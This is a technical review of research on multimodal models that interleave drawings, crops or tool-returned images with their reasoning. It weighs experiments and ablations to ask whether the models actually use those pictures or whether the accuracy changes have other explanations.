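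They argue that the three checks are enough to make the drawing a working part of the solution. But the checks assess only the drawing, not how the model used it. An algebraic solution to the parabola problem earns 1 + 3β if the figure beside it is accurate, legible and consistent with the text, the same reward as a solution that reads the quadrant from the figure. A model can also rely on a drawing that fails the checks, for example by taking the wrong root from a mirror-image figure.

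The reward could still indirectly encourage the model to rely on its figures. If the model reaches the right answer more often when it uses a good figure, the first term of the reward favors using one. But that term rewards correct answers however the model gets them, and would do so without the verifiers.

The formal verifier may also be less strict than its definition suggests. It is supposed to test constraints that follow from the problem, but the published prompt contains only the rendered picture and the script, with instructions to test the relations visible in the picture. A neat drawing of the wrong triangle could pass because the relations it shows would be true of that triangle.

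### What the ablation shows

Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation, retraining the model with each of the three verifiers removed in turn. They also tried RL without any of the verifiers but with a reward for scripts that run. The drawing score in this table is the average of three automatic judges' scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training of the interleaved model | Accuracy | Drawing score |
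|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.48% | 35.23 |
| RL, executable scripts only | 64.29% | 35.65 |
| RL without the formal verifier | 65.88% | 37.15 |
| RL without the semantic verifier | 66.24% | 39.37 |
| RL without the visual verifier | 66.53% | 38.31 |
| RL with all three verifiers | 74.83% | 45.37 |

Removing any one verifier lowered accuracy by between 8 and 9 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the three complement one another, and the result is consistent with a three-step process that fails if any step fails. The best and worst of the three reduced versions are only about seven problems apart, which is too small a difference to interpret.

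None of the reduced versions matched the 68.13% that the text-only model reached with SFT alone. So the score with all three verifiers is the only evidence here that a model does better by drawing than by writing text. If that score came from one lucky training run, the reversal would disappear.

That comparison also changes two things at once, because the interleaved model both drew and received feedback on its drawings. Much of this feedback concerned the mathematics. The semantic verifier is instructed to check that the coordinates, equations and order of lengths in the construction match the written derivation, and to judge whether the construction is geometrically correct. A model that wrongly computes C as (2, 4) and plots it there is therefore likely to lose reward for an algebra mistake. Feedback on intermediate steps could make the written reasoning more accurate even if the model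 never used its drawings. A fairer control would give the text-only model a comparable grader for its intermediate results.

RL can also produce large gains without rewarding drawing. In *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch and Enabling Visual Alignment*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a related model to write plotting code for the supplied diagram and then solve the problem. They followed SFT with RL that rewarded only the correct answer and the required layout. Accuracy on their 268 test problems rose from 26.5% to 37.7%, a gain of 11 points, compared with Faire's gain of 12 on different problems.

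### Better drawings are not evidence of use

SFT raised the drawing score from the untrained model's 14.85 to 35.23, and RL then raised it to 45.37, so about two-thirds of the improvement came before RL. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole increase to RL and present it as the point at which drawing became part of the reasoning. Accuracy, by contrast, rose mostly during RL, by 12.4 points compared with 2.8 during SFT.

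That contrast fits their theory, since drawings might start to help accuracy only when the model starts to use them. It fits equally well with RL improving the written reasoning and the drawings separately. In *GeoSVG-RL* (2026), a model drew diagrams from descriptions, with no problem to solve. SFT left local geometric errors, which RL with automatic checks then reduced. So rewarding good drawings can improve them even when no later reasoning could use them.

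The judges that assign the drawing score also closely resemble the verifiers that supplied the reward, so Faire was trained on something close to its own test. Zhang and colleagues respond that human ratings correlated strongly with the automatic scores across models (r = 0.96). This is good evidence that people find Faire's diagrams better, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them.

They apply the same reasoning to other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest accuracy on their test but a drawing score of only 19.86. They suggest that it solved the problems through text or prior knowledge and drew as a "detached ritual". That may be right, but a low drawing score doesn't show it, because a model can read one correct feature from a poor figure. Gemini's result shows that a model can do well on these problems without good drawings, which makes it harder to attribute Faire's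 accuracy to its figures.

Their last piece of evidence is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each token it writes. Among the 100 tokens whose entropy rose most between SFT and RL, drawing terms accounted for 23% of the increase, numbers for 21% and code for 18%. They interpret this as a shift from copying templates to deliberate construction. But higher entropy on a drawing term means that the model has become less certain about what to draw. These figures don't show whether its next deduction depends on what it drew. It would also help to know how common each kind of token is, since drawing terms may top the list partly because interleaved solutions contain so many of them.

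### Does the model ever see the picture?

In the paper's formula, each step depends on the rendered pictures, but the paper doesn't describe pausing generation during training to render the script in GeoGebra and return the picture to the model. The verifiers render the scripts after the model has finished writing, to calculate the reward.

Zhang and colleagues argue for the visual verifier on the grounds that overlapping labels would block information on its way from the drawing to the solver. That reason doesn't apply if the solver never receives the picture. Yet removing the verifier lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, so either the solver does receive the picture or the verifier helped in another way. It may have helped by catching mathematical errors, since it is also instructed to check whether the diagram is mathematically correct and consistent with the solution.

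One passage in the appendix describes a different process, in which the system checks each diagram before using it in later reasoning and rejects incorrect constructions. If these checks also ran during testing, Faire would have had outside help that the text-only model lacked, and part of its 3.62-point lead would come from the checker.

Zhao and colleagues built a geometry system that does return a diagram. When the model proposes an auxiliary line that matches the reference solution, the system adds the reference instruction and its correct diagram to the context, and the model continues from there. This raised accuracy from 41.17% to 42.97%. Some of the 1.8-point gain may not come from reading the diagram, because the system adds this material only after a correct proposal, so the model can infer that its proposal was right.

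In a separate test, the models received the correct line from the start. The diagram alone lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, and the written instruction alone raised it by 0.56. Together they raised it by 1.22 points, or 1.63 when the new lines in some of the diagrams were bold red. These models had not been trained to use such diagrams, so drawings might be able to help more than this. Still, a correct figure helped them little, which makes it less likely that reading figures accounts for most of Faire's 12-point gain from RL.

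Zhao and colleagues also noticed that models often set up coordinates and solved geometry problems with algebra. The parabola problem is suited to this approach because it comes with coordinates. On such problems, a model may have little need for a figure, even if it can use one.

### Other explanations for the fall

The format itself may have lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues write that inserting plotting steps disrupts reasoning by forcing the model to alternate between deduction and code. This disruption could occur even in a model that uses the diagrams it draws.

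The best support for this explanation comes from an experiment without drawings. *When to Think, When to Speak* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to alternate private reasoning with pieces of the final answer. SFT taught the models the new format but lowered their accuracy, and RL that graded only the final answer restored it. The paper attributes the loss to a distribution shift, since the models had to reason in a format unlike the one they were used to. Accuracy also fell and then recovered in Faire, so that pattern alone can't show that RL taught the model to use drawings.

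But writing code doesn't always lower accuracy. In *GeoMathCode*, Zhang, Dai and Freitas (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3-VL model of the same size on 10,000 geometry solutions that alternate reasoning with Python drawing code. The model scored 0.48 both with and without the code. This is the closest comparison to the Faire result. It is unclear from the main text whether the version without code was trained separately or was the same model answering in another format. If it was the same model, the comparison shows that writing code doesn't lower accuracy at test time, but not whether learning to write it does.

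Zhang, Dai and Freitas conclude that the code is an auxiliary output and that the model reasons mainly in text. Equal accuracy shows that the code was not useful, but the model might still have relied on it. They also found that the model's internal vectors for reasoning steps and code steps form separate clusters. Information could still pass between the clusters, so this doesn't show that the model ignored the code either.

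SFT helped when the code came before the reasoning instead of interrupting it. Lin and colleagues found that learning to write plotting code for the supplied diagram raised accuracy more than learning to caption it. In *MINT-CoT* (2025), SFT on solutions that contained selected parts of the original image, but required no drawing, also beat text-only SFT on a geometry test. If the format generally lowers accuracy, the effect probably depends on what the model has to insert and how often it must switch.

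Accuracy may have fallen because solutions with several scripts are longer than the same solutions in text. In a longer solution, the model has more places to make a mistake, and the earlier deductions are further back when it needs them. It may also reach the output limit before it gives an answer. The paper doesn't break down the errors by length. Researchers could separate the effect of length from that of drawing by counting the solutions that were cut off and by training a model on solutions padded with irrelevant code of the same length.

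**The model may have relied on faulty drawings.** After SFT, its drawings scored an average of 35.23 out of 100, so many of them had serious flaws. One of the published problems shows how a flaw could cause a wrong answer. It asks which of four pictures could show the graphs of y = −x + k and y = k/x together. If k is negative, the second curve lies in the second and fourth quadrants. A model that draws it in the first and third, then chooses the option that looks most like its drawing, will be wrong because it relied on that drawing. Zhang and colleagues show a graph problem on which the SFT model did draw curves in the wrong quadrants. They present it as imitation, but a wrong drawing followed by a wrong answer could equally mean that the model relied on the drawing.

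Data from Lin and colleagues fit this explanation. When their model correctly copied the marks on a diagram, such as lengths and right angles, into its code, it solved 43 of 84 problems (51%). When it made a mistake in the marks, it solved 16 of 105 (15%). Whether the code could run made almost no difference, with 38% correct when it could and 37% when it couldn't. The model may have been reasoning from the marks in its own code, right or wrong. But harder diagrams probably cause both copying mistakes and wrong answers, so some of the gap between 51% and 15% would exist even if the code had no influence.

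These explanations predict different results if someone changes the drawings:

| Explanation | Correct the SFT model's drawings | Spoil the RL model's drawings |
|---|---|---|
| The SFT model ignores its drawings and RL teaches it to use them | No change in accuracy | Accuracy falls |
| Both models use their drawings, but those of the SFT model are often wrong | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
| Neither model uses its drawings, and the format costs accuracy until RL | No change in accuracy | No change in accuracy |

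If more than one explanation is true, the changes would be partial. If the model never receives the rendered picture, researchers would have to change the script, and they should let the model rewrite everything after it. Faire-Bench already has a checked script for every problem, so the corrected drawings exist. Some scripts would need editing first because they give away the answer, for example by plotting P at (√2, 2).

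## Does training on interleaved examples lower accuracy in other cases?

Training on interleaved examples lowers accuracy in some cases and raises it in others, sometimes for the same model, so the geometry result is not a general rule. After learning to draw routes, ThinkMorph solved 87% of a set of mazes, while a copy trained on text alone solved 49%. On bar charts, though, ThinkMorph was slightly less accurate with drawing than the text-only copy, and on rotation puzzles another model trained to draw did no better than guessing. It is hard to tell why the cases differ because few of the experiments changed only the drawings.

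### Mazes, jigsaws, photographs and charts

Gu and colleagues ran the experiment closest in design to the geometry one. They fine-tuned separate copies of BAGEL-7B, a unified model, on interleaved, text-only and image-only solutions. The questions covered 6,000 mazes, 6,000 jigsaws, 6,990 searches for an object in a photograph and 6,000 bar charts. Each interleaved solution has text, one picture and then more text, while an image-only solution goes straight from the picture to the answer.

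| Test | Before training | Text only | Image only | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 0.83% | 49.17% | 85.50% | 86.67% |
| Jigsaws | 35.00% | 63.50% | 61.25% | 73.75% |
| Missing corner of a picture (jigsaw training) | 67.33% | 68.67% | 47.33% | 73.33% |
| Small objects in photographs (search training) | 55.49% | 56.02% | 58.63% | 63.87% |
| Bar charts | 62.05% | 81.66% | 73.08% | 79.78% |
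| Visual details in photographs (chart training) | 70.33% | 76.33% | 73.00% | 82.66% |

On mazes, the image-only copy did almost as well as the interleaved one, so the written reasoning added very little. On charts, the text-only copy did best. Gu and colleagues explain that the relevant bars and their values are already in the text, so highlighting the bars is redundant. But when the test was on details in photographs, chart training with pictures helped more than chart training without them.

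Some of these leads shrank or disappeared when the researchers sampled one solution per question with some randomness. The text-only and interleaved copies tied at 65.33% on missing corners, and the lead on small objects fell from 7.9 points to 4.7. The maze result barely changed.

Training the text-only model on four times as many examples did not close the gap. It scored 47.17% on mazes, slightly below its earlier result. But the written solutions in the two training sets also differed. For the interleaved maze examples, GPT-4.1 was shown a correct route, found by a search algorithm, when it wrote the second piece of text. For the text-only examples, it had to solve the task step by step. Worse solutions in the text-only set could account for some of the 37.5-point difference.

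A result on another model makes that less likely to be the main reason. As a text-only baseline, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images but cannot generate them, on Gu and colleagues' maze examples. Its accuracy was 43.17%, close to that of the text-only BAGEL.

### More practice with pictures

*ThinkMorph-SSL*, the successor from November 2026, added a training stage before the model sees any questions. In this stage, the model receives a damaged picture (for example, one that is scrambled, noisy or missing its color), describes it, generates the restored picture and describes that. It trains on about 271,000 of these examples, then on about 180,000 interleaved solutions to questions.

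The resulting model beat BAGEL by an average of 11.33 points across twelve benchmarks when BAGEL reasoned in text with a limit of 4,000 tokens. In that setting, BAGEL often stopped without answering the harder spatial questions, and it did better on them when it answered directly. Compared with BAGEL's direct answers, the trained model's average gain is about 9.1 points, and its 20-point gain on the SpatialViz benchmark disappears. It scores lower than BAGEL on four of the twelve benchmarks, by 5.9 points on one and by about half a point or less on the other three. Both baselines are the model before this training, so the gains include everything it learned from some 450,000 examples, not only how to use pictures.

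In another comparison, all models had the same training on questions, and those that had practiced first scored 6.49 points higher on average over three benchmarks. Practicing first also worked better than mixing the two kinds of example. On MindCube, a test of reasoning across viewpoints, models that practiced first reached 66.6%, while those trained on the mix stayed near 57%.

Before any of this training, BAGEL scored 47.4% on 500 spatial questions using text alone and 41.2% when it had to generate a picture first. Replacing its picture with a correct one raised the score only to 42.0%, so bad drawings explain little of the 6.2-point loss.

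### Rotation puzzles

Zha and colleagues built puzzles in which two views of a shape show a rotation, and the model must choose the picture of another shape rotated the same way. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. They trained several systems on 4,000 two-dimensional puzzles, each with a correct picture of the rotated shape in its solution. After text-only supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL scored 48.25%. BAGEL, fine-tuned with the ThinkMorph recipe, scored 22.5%. On a three-dimensional version, the text-only model scored 44.5% to 71.75% on three test sets, while BAGEL stopped producing either pictures or answers and scored 0%.

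This comparison changes the base model as well as the format. Training a text-only BAGEL on the same puzzles would show whether drawing caused the low score. The score was 0% because the model gave no answers, which also looks more like a failed training run than a loss of accuracy caused by drawing. Other ways of adding pictures gave mixed results on the flat puzzles. LatentUM, which generates discrete visual tokens, scored 29.25%, and the latent-token method from *Machine Mental Imagery* scored 47.75%, almost the same as text-only SFT. Zha and colleagues' system, WM-VLM, scored 87.5%, so interleaved training can work on these puzzles.

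They also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL on the same solutions, one with the pictures left in and one with a placeholder word in place of each picture. The best scores were 30.0% with the pictures and 49.5% with the placeholder. Qwen2.5-VL can't generate images, so it presumably had to answer the test questions without them. If it had learned to compare the options with a correct picture, it would have had nothing to compare them with during the test. The loss of accuracy would then have come from learning to rely on drawings rather than from ignoring them.

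Yang, Naharas and colleagues (2026) found a smaller drop in accuracy in a similar set-up in *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on solutions to puzzles, science problems and visual searches, and tested it on photographs and other general visual tasks, again with no intermediate pictures at test time. Text-only SFT averaged 56.2% and interleaved SFT 54.9%. The model scored 57.8% before fine-tuning. Each fine-tuned score comes from a single training run.

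### Do inserted pictures disrupt the text that follows?

Yang and colleagues also measured how having pictures in a solution affects a model's predictions. They calculated the prediction loss on each token of written solutions to game and counting problems, with and without the pictures. The table shows how much the pictures raised the loss at different points in the solution.

| Point in the solution | Checkers | Connect Four | Counting objects |
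|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 2.68 | 1.77 | 3.02 |
| 100% | 4.53 | 2.29 | 3.91 |

The increase also grew with the number of pictures, from 0.38 with three to 2.19 with five, 5.15 with seven and 5.99 with nine. To test the effect of irrelevant content, the researchers put each picture on a larger gray canvas, which added 50% more visual content but no information. The increase at the end of the solution rose from 4.53 to 5.12 for checkers, from 2.29 to 3.50 for Connect Four and from 3.91 to 9.90 for counting.

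These are very large effects. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 4.53 means that a typical correct token received about one ninetieth of the probability it had without the pictures. One would expect such a model to fail almost completely, but its answers suffered much less. Yang and colleagues gave the model the opening steps of a correct solution and let it finish:

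| Counting objects | With pictures | Without pictures | With gray padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pictures | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| 5 pictures | 60% | 62% | 56% |
| 7 pictures | 60% | 66% | 58% |

Accuracy rose with a few pictures but fell slightly with a longer series. Connect Four showed the same pattern at much lower accuracy, with 8% against 4% for three pictures and 14% against 16% for seven. All the scores are even percentages, which would fit 50 problems per game. If so, a six-point difference is three problems. Padding had a more consistent effect, lowering accuracy in all six comparisons.

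The experiment is relevant to the explanation that the format itself lowers accuracy, because it shows that correct pictures can make the following text harder to predict. It doesn't show that a model ignores its pictures, because removing them changes the predictions this much. The predictions depend on the pictures being there, though perhaps not on what they show.

### Problems stated in words

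Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CoVA-SFT*, tried using drawings for problems that contain no picture, such as those about family relationships, seating plans, schedules and chess positions. Their 51,904 training solutions contain 222,046 pictures, which Claude 4.5 Sonnet drew with plotting code and checked. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to produce 128 latent visual tokens in place of each picture.

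The trained model, CoVA, averaged 38.2% on 17 tasks, more than twice the 16.8% of the next-best interleaved system. But the model it started from scored 51.2% by reasoning in text. Unlike in the geometry experiment, accuracy fell, even though CoVA was trained on the same 17 tasks.

| Kind of problem | Starting model, text only | CoVA |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 80.3% | 47.2% |
| Layouts | 76.3% | 53.4% |
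| Graphs and relationships | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| Games | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics | 27.3% | 8.5% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain on graphs to the difficulty of keeping track of many connections in prose. The published scores for the four graph tasks average 68.0%, not 62.0%, but CoVA leads with either average. CoVA scored 83.6% on family relationships, up from the starting model's 39%, and 93.8% on following chains of connections, up from 31%, but it scored lower than the starting model on the other two graph tasks. Among the games, accuracy rose from 50% to 77% on mazes but fell from 20% to 0% on sudoku.

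The text-only model had no training on these problems. Fine-tuning it on written solutions might have produced the same gains on family relationships. It might also have produced the same losses elsewhere, since a model that already reasons at length can get worse by learning to copy another model's solutions.

### What could explain the split?

| Task | Text only | Interleaved | What else differed |
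|---|---|---|---|
| School geometry | 68.13% | 62.48% | Possibly the written solutions |
| Mazes | 49.17% | 86.67% | The written solutions |
| Bar charts | 81.66% | 79.78% | The written solutions |
| Flat rotations, BAGEL drawing | 48.25% | 22.50% | The base model |
| Flat rotations, Qwen2.5-VL | 49.50% | 30.00% | No pictures at test time |
| General visual tests | 56.2% | 54.9% | No pictures at test time |
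| Problems in words (CoVA) | 51.2% | 38.2% | No fine-tuning for the text-only model |

The number of training examples doesn't predict whether accuracy rises or falls. Accuracy rose for mazes with 6,000 examples, but fell for geometry with 4,643 and for CoVA with nearly 52,000.

Whether a model can solve a task with text alone is a better guide to whether drawing will help. Drawing helped most on mazes, where text-only training left half the problems unsolved, and did nothing for charts. Zha and colleagues have more direct evidence from models that had not trained on their puzzles. They gave the models the written reasoning from a solution, with or without its correct pictures. Qwen3.8-27B, a much stronger model, can solve flat rotation puzzles by turning the shape into coordinates. It scored 93.0% on these with the text alone and 87.5% with the pictures added. On the easiest set of three-dimensional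 puzzles, it scored 32.75% with the text alone and 88.75% with the pictures added. Adding pictures therefore helped the model greatly where its text reasoning was weak and hurt it slightly where that reasoning was strong. School geometry, which models often solve with algebra, may be closer to the flat puzzles.

But even when a task needs a picture, the model must be able to draw it. Zha and colleagues suggest that BAGEL does well on mazes because its original training included a lot of interleaved material, but that this material did not prepare it for rotations. The practice stage in *ThinkMorph-SSL* supports the general idea, since earlier practice with pictures raised later accuracy. Nobody has yet tested the specific claim by giving BAGEL practice in drawing rotated shapes, or by giving the fine-tuned BAGEL correct drawings to see whether it could use them.

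The number of pictures may also matter. ThinkMorph's solutions contain one, while CoVA's contain more than four on average, which fits the disruption that Yang and colleagues measured. The number of pictures can't be the whole explanation, because the flat rotation puzzles also use a single picture. This could be tested directly by training one model on solutions to the same problems with one, three and five pictures.

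### Gains without pictures at the time of answering

Even where interleaved training raises accuracy, the model may not be using its pictures when it answers. In the clearest example, Yang and colleagues used their interleaved model to teach a student model that reasons only in text. The student learns to match the teacher's word probabilities and to look at the part of the original image that the teacher's picture came from. It averaged 61.8% on the general visual tests, seven points above its teacher. The size of this gain is uncertain, because three other settings of the training weights gave only 56.2% to 56.7%. The student's answers still mention what a "zoomed-in view" shows, although no such view exists. Pictures seen in training can improve where a model looks in the original image, and ThinkMorph may have benefited in the same way.

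ThinkMorph's results on some tests suggest that drawing can lower accuracy. The chart-trained copy skipped the drawing on 5.3% of the questions about visual details and got 81.25% of those right. When it drew on the same questions, it got 73.96% right. Gu and colleagues say elsewhere that forcing it to draw left its answers unchanged, but drawing didn't help by either account. The model chose not to draw on these questions, so they may be the ones that needed a drawing least.

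*ThinkMorph-SSL* found the opposite pattern. Its researchers sampled eight solutions to each problem and compared those with and without pictures. On a benchmark of spatial questions about several images, 31.3% of the solutions with pictures were right, compared with 18.5% of those without. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the pictures caused the better answers. The questions have four options, so 18.5% is worse than guessing, which suggests that many of the solutions without pictures had failed in some other way.

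Mazes are the task where the model is most likely to be using its drawings, because the image-only copy of ThinkMorph wrote no reasoning between the drawn route and its answer. But learning to draw routes could also have taught it to find them, so it might list the right moves whatever the picture showed. Replacing the drawn route with a different safe one would show whether the answer follows the drawing.

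## Do models use the crops and marked-up images that tools return?

Models use some of the pictures that tools return, but the evidence differs between tasks. Models that crop photographs to find small objects gave almost the same answers when researchers replaced the crops with the wrong part of the photograph or removed them. When four models answered questions about simple 3D scenes, however, corrupting the marked-up copies of the scenes lowered their accuracy by an average of 14 points. Correct pictures helped little or not at all in either task.

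### Replacing the crops

Liu and colleagues tested two models that can crop a photograph and look at the enlarged piece. One, DeepEyes (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), learned by RL without first seeing example solutions. The other, Pixel-Reasoner, learned from examples before RL. The questions came from V\* Bench, which has 191 multiple-choice questions about small objects in crowded photographs, and HR-Bench, which uses images at 4K and 8K resolution.

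In one test, GPT-4o inserted small mistakes into the text of each solution while the crops stayed the same. In the other test, the researchers replaced each crop with a different part of the photograph and kept the text. They set the sampling temperature to 0 to limit random variation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | What changed | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner |
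|---|---|---|---|
| V\* Bench | Text | −13.09 | −8.20 |
| V\* Bench | Crops | −1.05 | −1.64 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Text | −13.25 | −4.51 |
| HR-Bench 4K | Crops | −0.75 | −0.14 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Text | −9.00 | −3.16 |
| HR-Bench 8K | Crops | +0.12 | −0.55 |

All the text effects are statistically significant, and none of the crop effects are. The crop effects are small because few outcomes changed, not because many changes cancelled out. The p-values match an exact McNemar's test, so we can calculate from them how many outcomes changed. On V\* Bench, wrong crops made four of DeepEyes's right answers wrong and two of its wrong answers right, changing 6 of 191 outcomes in total. Mistakes in the text changed 41. On the 183 questions where Pixel-Reasoner made crops, wrong crops changed 5 outcomes and mistakes in the text changed 15.

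These results don't show that the models ignored their crops. The test measures a direct effect, so anything the model had written about the original crop stayed in the solution, while the mistakes that GPT-4o inserted could change that description. A model that used each crop only to write a description of it would therefore get much the same results as a model that never used its crops.

The wrong crops were also easy to disregard. Each one showed a real part of the same photograph, so it didn't contradict anything, and the full photograph was still in the context.

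Models can be just as insensitive to the image supplied with the problem. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, researchers swapped that image partway through the reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were nearly three times as vulnerable to the swap as their ordinary counterparts, and larger models did no better. Models paid more attention to the image when the user told them to look again, but not when they themselves said they were looking again. Once a model has written about a picture, it may rely on what it wrote instead of the picture, whether the picture is a crop or the original.

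### What the crops showed

In the same study, GPT-4o judged the crops for relevance (support for the model's answer) and sufficiency (enough information to answer correctly).

| Test | Measure | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| V\* Bench | Relevance | 50.0% | 26.2% |
| V\* Bench | Sufficiency | 59.4% | 41.0% |
| HR-Bench 4K | Relevance | 38.1% | 32.4% |
| HR-Bench 4K | Sufficiency | 44.1% | 41.6% |
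| HR-Bench 8K | Relevance | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| HR-Bench 8K | Sufficiency | 25.8% | 34.0% |

Published scores for DeepEyes on V\* Bench range from 84% to 90%. If GPT-4o's judgments are right, DeepEyes must have answered about a third of the questions correctly with a crop that didn't support its answer. For those questions, it probably took the answer from the original photograph. This is better evidence that DeepEyes doesn't use its crops than the small direct effect is, because a model can't copy an answer from a crop that doesn't show it.

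The results behind these averages varied widely by type of question. On questions about an object's attributes, such as its color, 75.7% of DeepEyes's crops were relevant and 85.4% were sufficient. On questions about the relative position of two objects, the figures were 10.4% and 19.4%. A tight crop of one object can't show where it is relative to another. But it could still help the model confirm that it has found the right object, and the coordinates in the crop command give that object's location. So a low sufficiency score doesn't always mean the crops were useless.

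For attribute questions, the crops usually showed the answer, yet replacing them reduced the number DeepEyes answered correctly by a net of only one out of 115. The model may have read these crops and put the result into words, or it may have seen the color in the photograph. Only a test that lets the model rewrite its text could distinguish these explanations.

### Removing the pictures

In the ICML position paper *Your VLM May Not Be Thinking with Interleaved Images*, Yang, Zhu and Huang (2026) argue that current models seldom think with the pictures in their solutions. They removed the pictures that tools returned to DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and Thyme, which writes code to edit images and do calculations. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reproduce their results in *Thinking Once Is Enough*. The table shows accuracy with and then without the pictures, next to that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general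 model from which DeepEyes was built.

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* Bench | 76.4% | 84.3% → 84.3% | 85.3% → 83.8% | 83.8% → 83.2% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 68.1% | 72.8% → 72.3% | 72.5% → 72.5% | 78.3% → 78.5% |
| HR-Bench 8K | 65.5% | 69.3% → 69.5% | 68.9% → 67.9% | 72.3% → 72.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite | 44.5% | 53.9% → 53.5% | 50.0% → 49.3% | 53.8% → 53.9% |

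They also ran four tests on charts, text in images, logic and mathematics. Across all 24 comparisons, removing the pictures lowered the score in 11, raised it in 7 and left it the same in 6. The largest fall was 1.5 points, or three questions, for Pixel-Reasoner on V\* Bench.

The three models do better than Qwen2.5-VL on photographs, and they keep nearly all of that advantage without the images that tools return. DeepEyes is 7.9 points ahead on V\* Bench either way. This is strong evidence that the returned images weren't useful at test time, but weaker evidence about whether the models' answers depended on them, because gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in a net score.

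Yang, Zhu and Huang attribute the gains mainly to better language generation after fine-tuning. An experiment from the DeepEyes paper, which Mao and colleagues reproduce, gives this idea some support. RL training with text-only reasoning raised accuracy on V\* Bench from 71.2% to 88.5%, almost as high as the 90.1% DeepEyes reached with crops. On HR-Bench 4K, the text-only version scored slightly higher, at 75.4% against 75.1%.

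On HR-Bench 8K, though, the text-only version scored 60.8%, down from 65.3% before training, while DeepEyes scored 72.6%. Training with crops apparently helped on the largest images, yet removing the crops from the finished model did not lower its score on them. Cropping during training may have taught the model where to look in the original image, as seems to have happened to the text-only student in the previous section. Or the text-only training run may have gone badly.

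Better language is also hard to separate from better use of the original photograph. Mao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training or crops. Partway through the network, their method selects the visual tokens that matter most to the question, keeps them at full detail and averages the rest into a coarse background. Accuracy rose by 9.9 points on V\* Bench and by 5.5 on HR-Bench 8K. The information needed for the additional correct answers was already in the model's encoding of the photograph. Fine-tuning might help a model use the same information better, which would be a visual improvement even without a new picture.

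Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested models with and without a crop-and-zoom tool during RL training with that tool. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. Training changed the tool's effect mainly by reducing the harm it did. The models made only limited progress in using crops to correct mistakes.

### Do tools help models solve more problems?

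A model might have the same overall accuracy with and without tools but solve different problems. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, using Thyme and DeepEyesV2, a successor to DeepEyes that also writes code. In one of their examples, an agent has to name the material of a glove. It writes a Python script that reloads and displays the original photograph without cropping or enlarging it, then answers. A model without tools gets the same question right on its first try.

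They compared each tool-using model with two alternatives. One was the same model told not to write code. The other was a text-only model, which they trained on about 53,000 solutions from DeepEyesV2's training data, with the tool calls rewritten as plain reasoning, and then with RL on 30,000 problems. At least one of these alternatives solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved.

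These percentages probably overstate how dispensable the tools are, because the tool-using model gets one attempt while the alternatives get two between them. On a four-option question that no model can solve, two random guesses include the right answer 44% of the time. The opposite error is also possible, because the tool-using model may have guessed correctly on some of the problems that only it solved.

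A bigger problem is that Thyme rarely used its tools. On the same collection of benchmarks, DeepEyesV2 called a tool on 28,144 questions and Thyme on 804. So for most questions, the comparison was between Thyme's answers under two different instructions, with no tool used in either case. Thyme's results in the removal experiment are also less informative, because removing pictures can't affect solutions that have none.

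Looking only at the questions where the models called a tool is more informative. The table compares their answers on these questions with the answers they gave when told not to write code.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

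Tools corrected as many of DeepEyesV2's answers as they made wrong. About 19% of outcomes differed between the two conditions, but some would have changed on a rerun anyway, and the conditions also had different instructions.

Mathematics and logic problems were the one clear exception. Thyme called a tool on 123 of them, and it got 27 right only with tools and 4 right only without them. If tools helped as often as they hurt, a difference that large would almost never occur by chance. Some of these calls may have returned calculated numbers, so the result is better evidence for the value of running code than for the value of pictures.

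Guo and colleagues also used another model to classify what each tool call contributed. This judge classified 56.6% of DeepEyesV2's calls on chart questions, and 63.6% on text-reading questions, as only confirming what the model had already concluded. Of the problems where the judge labelled a call's contribution as new, correct and used, DeepEyesV2 had solved 59.7% without tools, and Thyme 79.4%. The judge received only finished traces, so its labels don't show that the model needed the tool.

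### The call or the result?

Two further tests by Guo and colleagues separate the tool call from what it returns. In one, they kept the code that the model had written but replaced the result with an empty placeholder. In the other, they deleted the code and kept the result. The model then produced its final answer from the altered solution. These are DeepEyesV2's scores on four of the benchmarks:

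| Test | Tools | Result blanked | Call deleted | Told not to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* Bench | 82.2% | 83.8% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| TreeBench (small objects in complex scenes) | 41.5% | 39.0% | 34.1% | 33.1% |
| ChartQA | 88.1% | 87.1% | 80.2% | 83.3% |
| MathVerse | 52.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 48.6% |

On TreeBench, tools raised the score by 8.4 points, and 5.9 of those points remained after the researchers blanked the tools' results. On ChartQA, 3.8 of the 4.8 points remained. Most of the benefit on these two tests therefore came from writing the tool call. This is plausible because the code can contain conclusions the model has already drawn, such as the values of the bars in a chart.

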